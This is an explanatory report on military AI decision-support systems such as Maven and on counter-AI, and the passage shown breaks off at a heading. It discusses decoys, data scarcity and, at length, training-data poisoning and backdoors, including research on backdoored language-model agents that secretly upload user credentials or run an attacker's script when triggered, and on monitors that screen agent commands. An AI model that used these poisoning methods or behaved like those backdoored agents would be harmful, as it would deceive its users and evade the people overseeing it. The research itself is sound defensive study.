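# How Military AI Depends on Data, Predictability and Trust, and How Adversaries Can Exploit It

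## What military AI does and what counter-AI means

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use to interpret data, predict events, recommend actions or steer machines. Most of it now learns from examples, whereas older software followed rules that engineers wrote by hand. *Digital Targeting* (King, 2024) found that armed forces had so far used AI mainly to process data for intelligence and targeting. Public debate, however, has focused on autonomous weapons, especially drone swarms.

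The usual tool for that work is a decision support system, which is software that turns military data into a picture of the situation, a prediction or a recommendation for a human decision-maker. Counter-AI is action to degrade, deceive or discredit an opponent's AI. How much counter-AI can achieve depends on how the software works and how heavily the opponent relies on it.

### How the software learns and how it errs

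Developers train a machine learning model by feeding it examples and adjusting its internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its outputs match the right answers. In operation, which engineers call inference, the model applies those numbers to new inputs. It can do very well on inputs that resemble its training examples and badly on others. A difference between training and operating conditions is called distribution shift, and it can occur without any action by an adversary. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps noticed one of their algorithms getting worse as the weather changed and had to work with its developers to improve it.

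A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as an image or a radar return, to a category such as "launcher". For images it is usually a neural network, in which early layers respond to edges, later layers respond to combinations of shapes, and the last layer scores each category. A language model learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and after further training it can summarise reports, answer questions and draft plans. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Saying "AI"* that one decision support system may contain several kinds of model, such as vision models for tanks and aircraft, other networks for radar or intercepted calls, and language models for briefings. They object to the word "AI" because a criticism of one kind often doesn't apply to another. Attacks often don't carry over either. For example, a paint scheme that fools an image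 classifier does not directly affect a language model that summarises intercepts.

Every classifier misses some real targets and flags some things that are not targets. Suppose a set of satellite images contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers. A classifier that catches 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will find 18 launchers, miss 2, and raise about 100 false alarms. Only about 15% of its flags are right, even though both error rates sound low, because launchers are so rare. Staff can require a higher score for a flag, which might reduce false alarms to 10 but also reduce the launchers found to 14. No setting eliminates both kinds of error, and an adversary can exploit either kind by hiding launchers or adding objects that look like them.

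### One launcher, from sensor to strike

A satellite passing over a mobile launcher parked at the edge of a wood might record an image with an ordinary camera or with synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radio echoes and so works at night and through cloud. Other evidence of the launcher could include an intercepted radio call or a villager's social media post about heavy trucks. Data fusion means matching such reports by time and place and working out which of them concern the same object.

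A classifier then scans the image. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes this step in the Maven Smart System, the US military's main decision support system, which runs on software from Palantir. Algorithms mark launchers, towed guns, radars and ships in satellite images, and a live map layer shows the detections to the whole staff at once. Fusion continues after detection. A detection with a 15% chance of being right on its own becomes much more credible if an intercept places a missile unit in the same wood.

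*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways about systems that include the newest general-purpose models, gives a worked example of planning a strike. The software gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm a strike would do to civilians nearby. An analyst picks one and asks for options, and the software pairs available aircraft or missiles with suitable munitions. New intelligence then shows that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only what is already in position. The revised plan uses a bomb with a larger blast radius and includes a new estimate of civilian harm. The commander, with a military lawyer, has to weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes.

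If the commander approves, the order goes to a firing unit. Analysts then examine new images of the site and record the damage in the system. A launcher marked as destroyed drops off the next ranked list. Developers can also use the results to retrain the classifier. The system improves through this feedback, but the feedback can also introduce errors. If the "launcher" was a wooden decoy and nobody notices, the database now counts one launcher fewer than the enemy has.

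Prediction is only part of what military AI does. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) defines an AI decision support system by six functions: it ingests data, generates insights for particular users, lets those users build their own displays, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares one body of knowledge among many people, and connects directly to existing systems. Much of the time saved comes from automating steps and connecting systems. Without such software, staff collect images, request permission and match munitions to targets by hand, and each handover can introduce errors.

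### How far armed forces now rely on these systems

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to apply AI to large volumes of drone video. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. The 18th Airborne Corps first tested the Maven Smart System in August 2020. The test did not go especially well, but two years later the system was central to the corps' targeting.

Maven became famous through a comparison of the corps with the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which many regard as the most efficient in US history. Probasco found that the corps could match that cell's performance with about 20 people; the earlier cell had used more than 2,000. Army leaders later set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. The comparison covers staffing and pace but doesn't measure whether the smaller team was right as often. It also grew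 out of a series of exercises in which no enemy was trying to corrupt the data.

Maven had about 20,000 active users in 2025. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and above 100,000 by September. The deputy defence secretary ordered the services to make Maven a formal, permanently funded programme. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). This saves effort but also lets a fault in one place reach many more headquarters than before.

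The growth followed the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. The Pentagon's chief AI officer put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. Nobody has published how many of those targets Maven found or how many it identified correctly, so the figures are good evidence of reliance on Maven but weak evidence of its accuracy. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note reports that Maven also includes Claude, a language model from the US company Anthropic. In November, Iran publicly accused the United States of using both in its military operations, according to *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (International Business Times, 2026).

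An older case shows why accuracy is hard to judge from outside. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home, but the US military rejected the claim. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reconstructs the event from Katrina Manson's book on Maven and earlier reporting by the US broadcaster NPR. The classifier was correct that there was a vehicle, but its detection could not establish whether the men inside were fighters.

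China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants similar tools. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, translated them with a language model, and read a large subset by hand. They found requests for decision support at every level, from software that predicts political unrest from news and social media to software that automatically matches intelligence from several sources by target location. One request was for the ability to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. The PLA sees these systems as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps.

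A request for proposals shows only demand, though, and most of these had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which looks more like experiment than deployment. The set leaves out classified contracts and counts topics such as virtual reality and smart manufacturing as "AI-related". It does show the direction of demand. It also reveals a likely weakness, because a system that forecasts events from open sources depends on material that anyone can publish.

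Less is publicly known about how the other armies at war use AI. Ukraine has adopted a system called Delta, and Israel has adopted two called Gospel and Lavender. Like Maven, these systems sift intelligence from many sources, mostly for targeting. In 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped Ukraine by using AI-processed data to find Russian targets, many of which Ukrainian artillery and rockets then struck. The company Clearview AI also offered Ukraine a facial recognition tool that it says draws on 2 billion images from Russian social media, but Wood and colleagues consider the tool's reliability unclear.

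The best evidence on Russia concerns drones. *From Data to Victory*, a September 2026 article in the US military journal Joint Force Quarterly, reports that both Russia and Ukraine use such analytics in drone warfare, and gives an example from Ukraine. Russian jamming cut the radio link between pilot and drone, so Ukraine turned to software that locks on to the target's pixels in the camera image and needs no link for the final approach. This overcame the jamming, and it meant that Russia had to attack what the camera records instead of the radio signal.

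### Why data and judgment become targets

An adversary who knows only that a military relies on AI does not yet know where to strike. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the international security scholar Jon Lindsay offer an answer from the economics of technology. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that AI makes people more important in war. They had explained their reasoning at length in the essay *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020).

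A decision can be divided into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape is a launcher. Judgment means deciding how good or bad the possible outcomes would be, such as hitting a fuel truck by mistake. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter to go with it. Similarly, machine learning has made prediction easier, which increases the value of the data and judgment that people use with it.

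Simple algebra shows this division. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a launcher, *B* the benefit of destroying a real one, and *C* the harm of hitting something else. If nothing else matters, a strike is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*). If the harm of a mistaken strike is nine times the benefit of a successful one, the commander should be more than 90% confident before striking. If the harm and benefit are equal, the threshold is 50%. The model estimates *p* from the satellite image, but *B* and *C* have to come from politics, law and the purpose of the war. An opponent can therefore interfere with the decision by making the estimate of *p* wrong, for instance with decoys, or by changing *B* or *C*, for instance by moving launchers in among civilians so that a mistaken strike does more harm.

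Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics. Where goals are clear but data are poor, automation is dangerous and can lead, for example, to targeting errors. Where data are plentiful but judgment is difficult, as in intelligence and planning, people and machines have to work together. Strategy and command, with poor data and difficult judgment, remain human work. War tends to make data worse and judgment harder, and an intelligent enemy does so deliberately. It may poison data, spread disinformation, or strain an alliance until its members no longer agree on what they are fighting for. If AI becomes good at solving one problem, the enemy will try to present a different one. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect wars between AI-equipped forces to be longer and less decisive.

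The Iran war fits that expectation so far. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do, yet nine months on Iran was still striking US forces in the region and few tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that targeting systems mostly serve to generate as many high-value targets as possible and don't show whether more strikes bring victory. We would expect this pattern if prediction were easy but judgment unsettled. But wars stall for many reasons, and this one would have to be compared with others before it could count as much of a test.

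A harder problem for the theory is that its line between prediction and judgment has blurred since 2022. The software in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example ranks targets and proposes strikes that keep civilian harm low, so it has already weighed some outcomes before a human sees the proposals. In their view, the system has then already framed the decision. Goldfarb and Lindsay can reply that the people who designed and tuned the software still chose the weights, and their 2020 essay allows for judgment that someone specifies in advance. That seems right, but it means that part of the judgment is made during development instead of at headquarters, where a commander may not know about it and an adversary may be able to influence it.

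### Counter-AI and its three points of attack

The term "counter-AI" is recent. The bibliography of an essay on The Forge, the Australian Defence College's website, gives a rough history of its use. The earliest titles containing the term date from 2020 and include an article on how to counter intelligence algorithms in the RUSI Journal, a British defence periodical. A 2023 US report used the term for offensive tools and techniques. By 2024, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University were explaining the term in a paper, and a Pentagon news story reported an official's warning of a coming battle between AI and counter-AI. The term may well have earlier uses, and the practice has older roots in military deception and in adversarial machine learning, the academic study of how to make models fail.

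Writers still use the term "counter-AI" loosely. The essay on The Forge also uses it for protecting one's own AI, and it lists ordinary cyberattacks alongside attacks on the models themselves. A cyberattack typically requires access to a guarded computer or network, but deceiving a model may require only changing something its sensors will record anyway, such as the appearance of a truck.

The same essay lists data, predictability and trust as three dependencies of AI. It does this in a single sentence while developing a strategy for Australia, and gives little argument for the claim. The grouping is still useful because each dependency has a definite place in the chain that ended in the strike on the launcher.

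| Link in the chain | Dependency | How the link can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training, before any operation | Data | Examples are too few, unlike the real battlefield, or corrupt |
| Sensors and fusion | Data | The launcher leaves no trace, or a decoy leaves a false one |
| Classifier | Data, predictability | The same kind of input produces the same mistake every time |
| Ranked recommendation | Predictability | An opponent guesses what the system will propose and prepares for it |
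| Human decision | Trust | Staff accept wrong outputs or ignore right ones |
| Strike and feedback | Data, trust | A hit on a decoy enters the records as a success |

Military AI can lack the data it needs even without enemy interference. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied how AI might speed up ammunition supply and the planning of air sorties, and concluded that the main obstacle was access to data, much of which sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. This problem already helps an adversary who wants to deprive such a system of data or mislead it.

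Commanders want an AI system that behaves consistently, because they cannot plan around one that does not. But consistency also helps adversaries. An input that fools the classifier today will probably fool it tomorrow, and an opponent who has watched a hundred of the system's recommendations may be able to anticipate the next.

Trust is most useful when it is calibrated, which means that people rely on the system in the cases where it is right and not in others. People who trust it too much let its errors through, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. People who trust it too little lose the benefit of having it, and an adversary may be able to cause this with little effort. A few decoys that draw expensive missiles do limited damage in themselves, but if they lead the staff to recheck every later detection by hand, the army again needs something closer to 2,000 people.

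## Training data: scarcity and poisoning

A classifier can only learn what its examples contain, and armed forces have few good examples of the things they most want to find. They have plenty of raw imagery. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by an executive at the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its pictures. But to train a classifier to find launchers, for example, someone has to mark where the launcher is in each picture, and most pictures don't contain one.

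### Few labels, mostly from past wars

Labels are expensive because people have to make them. According to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*, Maven's training set contains at least 4 million hand-labelled images of military objects. Labellers need practice to tell a launcher from a fuel truck, and they also need a security clearance if the images are secret. Secrecy also limits how much outside researchers can help. To test attacks on military object detectors for *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) had to collect public pictures of tanks, trucks and cars themselves, and ended up with 1,456.

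Training images of the newest weapons are scarce because armies hide them in peacetime. An opponent may have only a handful of pictures of a new launcher, and those may show it at a parade or a test site. A military has the most imagery from wherever it last fought. Maven's first algorithm went to the Middle East in December 2017 to sort video from ScanEagle drones, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Katrina Manson, whose book on Maven came out in 2026, told The Wire China how the system later moved from the desert to the South China Sea.

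Training lowers the average error over all the examples, so a model trained on a lopsided set can still make many mistakes on the rarer kind. Suppose 95% of the images show desert and 5% show snow, and the finished model recognises 90% of vehicles in desert but only 30% in snow. A test on the same mix would give an overall recognition rate of 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30% = 87%, which looks fine, but in an Arctic exercise the model would recognise only 30% of vehicles. If most tanks in the examples stand on sand, the model may also have learned to treat sand as evidence of a tank, which would make it less likely to recognise one on snow.

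Maven had this problem, though the public figures are old. A week into the first combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and building types with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine. Press reports in 2024 gave a success rate of about 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's training examples came mostly from deserts, and it did worse in snow. The 80% and 60% figures come from different tasks, so they don't show that Maven's performance declined.

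Later accounts give no comparable accuracy figures. CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since 2024, but this refers to the whole system. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's image-recognition work in 2022, now accredits models against formal criteria. MeriTalk reported that one of Maven's models was among the first two to pass, but gave no score. GZERO Media (2026), introducing an interview with Manson, still listed failure in unfamiliar environments among the technology's limits. Maven may now be far more than 60% accurate, but outsiders can't tell whether it still performs worse in unfamiliar terrain.

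Scarcity also leads military developers to use data and models that an adversary may have been able to tamper with. Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO note that developers increasingly start from public datasets and ready-made models, because building everything themselves is very slow and sometimes impossible.

### How poisoning works

Data poisoning means corrupting the examples a model learns from so that it later makes errors that help the attacker. To protect the launcher at the edge of the wood, an attacker would first need some access to the training set, perhaps through a labelling contractor or a public dataset that the developer downloads. The attacker then adds images of launchers that carry a small painted mark and labels them "civilian truck". Because the mark always appears with that label, the model learns to associate the two during training. When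 a real launcher carries the mark months later, the classifier misses it.

In symbols, the attacker's problem is to

choose *P*, with |*P*| ≤ *k*, to maximise *A*(*θ*(*D* ∪ *P*)),

where *θ*(*S*) is the value of *θ* that minimises the sum of ℓ(*θ*; *x*, *y*) over all examples (*x*, *y*) in *S*.

Here *D* is the clean data, *P* is the set of poisoned examples, and *D* ∪ *P* is the two sets combined. The attacker can insert at most *k* poisoned examples. The loss ℓ measures how wrong a model with internal numbers *θ* is about an input *x* with label *y*, and *θ*(*D* ∪ *P*) is the model that ordinary training produces from the combined data. *A* is the damage this model does, by the attacker's own measure. The attacker controls only *P*, and the developer unwittingly trains the model on the combined data. Solving the problem exactly would mean training a new model for every candidate *P*, and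 the attacker rarely knows *D*. In practice, attackers choose poisoned examples by a simple recipe and hope it works on the developer's model.

The choice of *A* depends on the attacker's aim. For general degradation, *A* is the error over all inputs. For a targeted error, it is the error on one kind of input, such as launchers that the attacker wants labelled as trucks. For a backdoor, *A* rewards errors when a chosen trigger is present and penalises them when it is absent, so that the model passes ordinary tests. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

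Even general degradation can escape notice if the test data come from the same corrupt source. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) took radar images of military vehicles and added noise to the background, in a pattern that depended on the vehicle's type, without altering the vehicle itself. The classifier trained on these images learned the noise, and it scored 99.86% on test images with the same patterns but 82.18% on clean ones.

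Liezenga and colleagues tested a backdoor on their own vehicle images. They pasted a small coloured patch into some of the training images, relabelled the objects in them as "military truck", and trained two common object detectors on the result. With 20% of the images poisoned, the patch produced the false label at most 10% of the time. With 40% poisoned, it did so 35% to 52% of the time, but the detectors also became obviously worse on clean images. Their F1 score, which combines the share of objects they find with the share of their labels that are right, fell from about 94 out of 100 to between 62 and 77. In many cases, the detectors mislabelled clean images as trucks about as frequently as patched ones, so the errors probably came mostly from the wrong training labels and not the patch. This is the most direct public test on military images, and it suggests the attack is weak. But the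 dataset is tiny, and nobody has shown what a few hundred patched images would do among millions.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that, at least for simple backdoors, the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share, which for a large language model would be an impractical amount of text.

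Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers set by training). Larger models were trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, so that a model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

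The same pattern held for a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. It also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The backdoor in that case made a model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

This is probably because clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so nothing in it teaches the model to ignore the trigger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyzes this in a model with a single artificial neuron. If the neuron cannot learn new features, the required trigger strength grows as π^(−1/2) as π, the poisoned share of the data, shrinks. If it can, the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4), because the neuron becomes a detector for the trigger. Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 10,000 then requires a trigger 10 times as strong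 instead of 100 times. This is a possible mechanism, but it is far from a theory of real language models.

The experiment leaves many questions unanswered. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, and its victims would notice it. The models were much smaller than today's leading ones, and the team didn't test whether the backdoors would last through the full training of a commercial assistant. The team also inserted the documents itself, so it didn't test whether an attacker could get them into the training data.

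Later work supports the finding about counts but not 250 as a general threshold. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues planted a backdoor in agents, which are language models that carry out commands on a computer. Once the system date reached 2026, the agent did the requested job but also uploaded the user's credentials without mentioning it. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, however few clean ones there were, and it became common from about 1,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which studied small add-ons that adapt an existing model, found that 23 examples were enough to backdoor a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 15 or fewer were enough for one with 7 billion. The number needed evidently depends on the behaviour and the training method.

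Pallakonda and colleagues also found that clean data help the attacker. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agents usually started uploading credentials even without the trigger, which made them easy to detect.

### False text on the open web

An outsider who wants to poison a language model has to publish text and hope that a developer collects it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi et al., 2026) estimates how often this would work for comments planted on other people's web pages. It simulated the attack on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those got past one developer's published filters. At these rates, a planted comment would survive for about 0.13% of the pages an attacker tried.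 Landing 250 comments would therefore take roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. But the planted comments averaged under 40 words, while the documents in the October 2025 experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may have much less effect.

The best-known suspected attempt at poisoning training data is the Pravda network, a set of pro-Kremlin websites that the French agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. It mostly copies material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more for language models than for human readers. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

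The peer-reviewed article *LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this. It reports a test in April 2025 in which four chatbots were asked 13 questions, repeatedly and from two countries. Of 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some caution. Almost all the citations came in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had not covered. The article attributes the citations to these "data voids", and it criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting even answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

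The lower figure seems the better guide to what an ordinary user would see, though 13 questions is a small sample. The two explanations also overlap, because filling a void is a sensible way to mislead a chatbot, and the article concedes that someone may create such voids deliberately. More importantly, the chatbots could search the web while answering, so neither audit shows that false text had entered a model's training data.

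*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, DFRLab, examined training data directly and found that Common Crawl held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The large open model it used for testing, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text up to December 2023, too early for most of this material. In tests with older propaganda, the model completed an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word, but it reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Common Crawl captured mostly blank pages from the pro-Chinese Glassbridge network, because its crawler doesn't run the scripts that load their text.

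DFRLab concludes that training data are already compromised, and it cites the 250-document result as a reason for alarm. Its evidence shows that some propaganda gets into training data, but not that it changes what a model says about a war. Making a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger is also a different task from shifting its opinion. Graf and colleagues tested something closer to opinion by training models on text that favoured, for example, Boeing over Airbus. When 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, chose the favoured name 19 percentage points more often than a clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the difference was under 3 points.

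### Routes into a military system

Classified image sets are much harder to reach than the web, because an adversary would need a breach or an insider. Souly and colleagues point out that contractors who supply fine-tuning data could be infiltrated, though researchers have hardly studied how practical this is. An adversary also controls how its own vehicles look, and so part of what future training images will show, but it can't choose the labels, which makes the attack harder.

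Borrowed datasets and models are more exposed because anyone can upload a dataset or an open-weight model (one whose parameters are free to download). In the SilentCall attack, the attacker publishes the model and so controls all of its training. The poisoned agents did about as well on 18 standard benchmarks as agents fine-tuned the same way on clean data, so an armed force that chose a model by its test scores would have no reason to reject them.

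Adversaries can also reach military systems through commercial language models. Maven has relied on one, Claude, and CSIS notes that such models learn from web text, books and code. Text from the open web can therefore influence software on a classified network without anyone breaking into it. However, commercial developers filter their data, and an outsider cannot test whether a planted fault survived.

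The trigger also has to reach the system, and the planted behaviour has to be useful to the attacker there. A patch on a truck reaches the system if the sensor can see it clearly. A command to upload files would achieve little on a network with no outside connection. Lowering a launcher's place in a target list would need no connection, but none of these experiments planted anything so subtle or found a poisoned model in military service.

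Retraining a model from scratch on clean data removes a fault, but reusing the contaminated dataset brings it back. Developers commonly take a middle course and train an existing model further on clean examples.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through that whole process. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned them into agents through three rounds of clean training. The trigger was a folder path containing a particular company's name, which could appear on that company's machines without the attacker putting it there. When triggered, the agent downloaded and ran the attacker's script. The success rate, counting at least one hit in 32 tries as a success, was 92% after the first clean round and 93% after the last. The smallest model reached only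 13%. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked far better than sample conversations that demonstrated it.

These are the strongest results on persistence, but the poisoned 0.1% of the text amounted to about half a million documents. With a rarer trigger, the success rate for the largest model was about 10%. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, still ten times the number in the October 2025 experiment, the success rate was 1.4% in a single run. Other evidence suggests that the effects of poisoning can fade. Further clean training slowly wore away the switch to German, and the planted preference for Boeing mostly disappeared. Perhaps a rule tied to a specific trigger lasts because later training seldom affects it, while a general preference gets mixed up with everything else the model learns. There is no comparable public test for image classifiers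 like Maven's, which developers update as new pictures arrive.

Replacing a model would remove any backdoor unique to it, but its successor could still have backdoors from training data the two share. The Pentagon decided in 2026 to drop Claude after a contract dispute unrelated to poisoning, and any successor will probably have been trained on much of the same web data.

### What filtering and backdoor detection achieve

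The easiest defence is to keep bad examples out of the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. But such blocklists miss a lot of propaganda, because it also appears on mainstream sites. For *SWARM* (2026), Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues asked trained coders to check 2,183 search results in nine languages for Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist missed most of the documents that supported those narratives. The best language model they tried, which judged the text itself, reached an F1 score of 73 out of 100. A backdoor written as ordinary technical prose would be even harder to detect.

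For images, Liezenga and colleagues trained a network to compress and rebuild normal pictures. It rebuilds unfamiliar patches badly, so a large error in one small area suggests poisoning. Given one poisoned and one clean image from their military set, the method ranked the poisoned one as more suspicious 94% of the time. That is a good result for a known style of visible patch. But poisoned images would be rare in a real dataset, which causes the same problem as it does with launchers. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of 4 million clean images, someone would have to check 40,000 of them.

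A developer who receives a finished model can't inspect its training data and has to examine the model itself. IARPA started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop ways of doing this. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026), describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters. It is fast, and works best on small models when the inspector can compare them with known clean and poisoned ones, but in large models the signs of a backdoor get lost. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would activate a backdoor. It takes far more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

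The teams could not easily move a detector from images to language. They also kept finding "natural" trojans, faults that nobody planted, such as relying on the surrounding grass to recognise a cow. An enemy can exploit these just like planted trojans, so even a model trained on perfectly clean data may have something like a backdoor. Removing a backdoor without harming the model remains an unsolved problem. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection obsolete for today's large language models because there are too many possible triggers to search. NIST, the US standards agency that hosted the programme's public leaderboard, warns that a detector's score applies only to the dataset it was tested on.

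Defenders can also monitor what a model does and leave its parameters alone. Pallakonda and colleagues put a small classifier in front of their agents to screen each command, and passed the suspicious ones to a language model that checked them against the user's request. Together, the classifier and language model caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. Every malicious command in the test was the same upload of credentials, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would catch other attacks. A credential upload is also easy to recognise as wrong once somebody looks at it, whereas a launcher that a poisoned classifier has labelled as a truck is listed in the same way as the real trucks.

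## Battlefield data: concealment, decoys and outdated records

An adversary who cannot alter a model's training data still controls much of what the model receives in operation. The adversary can easily hide a launcher under a net or park a wooden copy beside it. The model then works as its developers intended, but its input misrepresents the battlefield.

Armies fooled sensors this way long before machine learning. In the 1960s and 1970s, US forces used computers to process readings from sensors in the jungles of Laos, hoping to disrupt North Vietnamese supply lines. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, call the project mildly successful at best and note that the enemy easily spoofed it by feeding the sensors false signals. In Kosovo in 1999, Yugoslav forces set out imitation tanks, guns and bridges. NATO aircraft bombed some of them, and people argued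 for years over how many real vehicles the air campaign had destroyed.

Battlefield data can fail in four ways. An opponent can withhold it by hiding, jamming or keeping silent, falsify it by imitating real targets, or flood the system with so much material that the important part gets lost. The data can also go out of date without any action by an opponent.

### How decoys dilute a list of targets

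Suppose an area holds 20 real launchers and 60 decoys. A classifier flags 90% of the launchers, which produces 18 correct alerts. If the decoys are crude and the classifier flags only 30% of them, they add 18 false alerts, so half of the 36 alerts are real. If the decoys are better and the classifier flags 80% of them, they add 48 false alerts, so only 18 of the 66 alerts, or 27%, are real.

In general,

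share of alerts that are real = *tL* / (*tL* + *fD*),

where *L* is the number of launchers, *D* is the number of decoys, *t* is the fraction of launchers that the classifier flags, and *f* is the fraction of decoys that it flags. A force that can't tell its alerts apart might spread *M* missiles over them, one to an alert. On average it will aim *M* times this share at real launchers. With 12 missiles, that comes to 6 launchers against the crude decoys and about 3 against the good ones.

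The defender can use more decoys of lower quality, but it would take 160 crude decoys to give the same protection as the 60 good ones. Concealment also helps. If the defender used the crude decoys and nets over the launchers halved *t* to 45%, 4 of the 12 missiles would be aimed at launchers instead of 6.

Now suppose the striking force adds a thermal camera and fires only where both sensors raise an alert. The camera also flags 90% of launchers, but only 30% of the good decoys, because most of them have no warm engine. If the two sensors err independently, a decoy that fools one is no likelier than any other decoy to fool the second. Each sensor then multiplies the odds that an alert is real:

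real alerts : false alerts = (*L*/*D*) × (*t*₁/*f*₁) × (*t*₂/*f*₂).

Here that is (20/60) × (0.9/0.8) × (0.9/0.3) = 1.125, so about 53% of the alerts are real.

| Situation | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real | Launchers among 12 targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crude decoys, one sensor | 18 | 18 | 50% | 6 |
| Good decoys, one sensor | 18 | 48 | 27% | 3.3 |
| Good decoys, thermal camera added | 16.2 | 14.4 | 53% | 6.4 |
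| Good decoys with heaters, thermal camera added | 16.2 | 38.4 | 30% | 3.6 |

The camera cancels out the improvement in the decoys, though the force now misses about two more real launchers. If the defender responds by putting a heater in each decoy, the camera flags 80% of them as well, and most of the gain disappears. The gain also disappears if the sensors are not independent. Two cameras whose classifiers were trained on the same pictures would tend to mistake the same decoys for real launchers.

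These numbers are invented, since armed forces don't publish how often their classifiers mistake decoys for real targets. Real staffs start with the highest-scoring alerts, or with those that an intercept supports, rather than picking at random. This helps as long as the decoys score lower than the launchers.

### Decoys in exercises and in war

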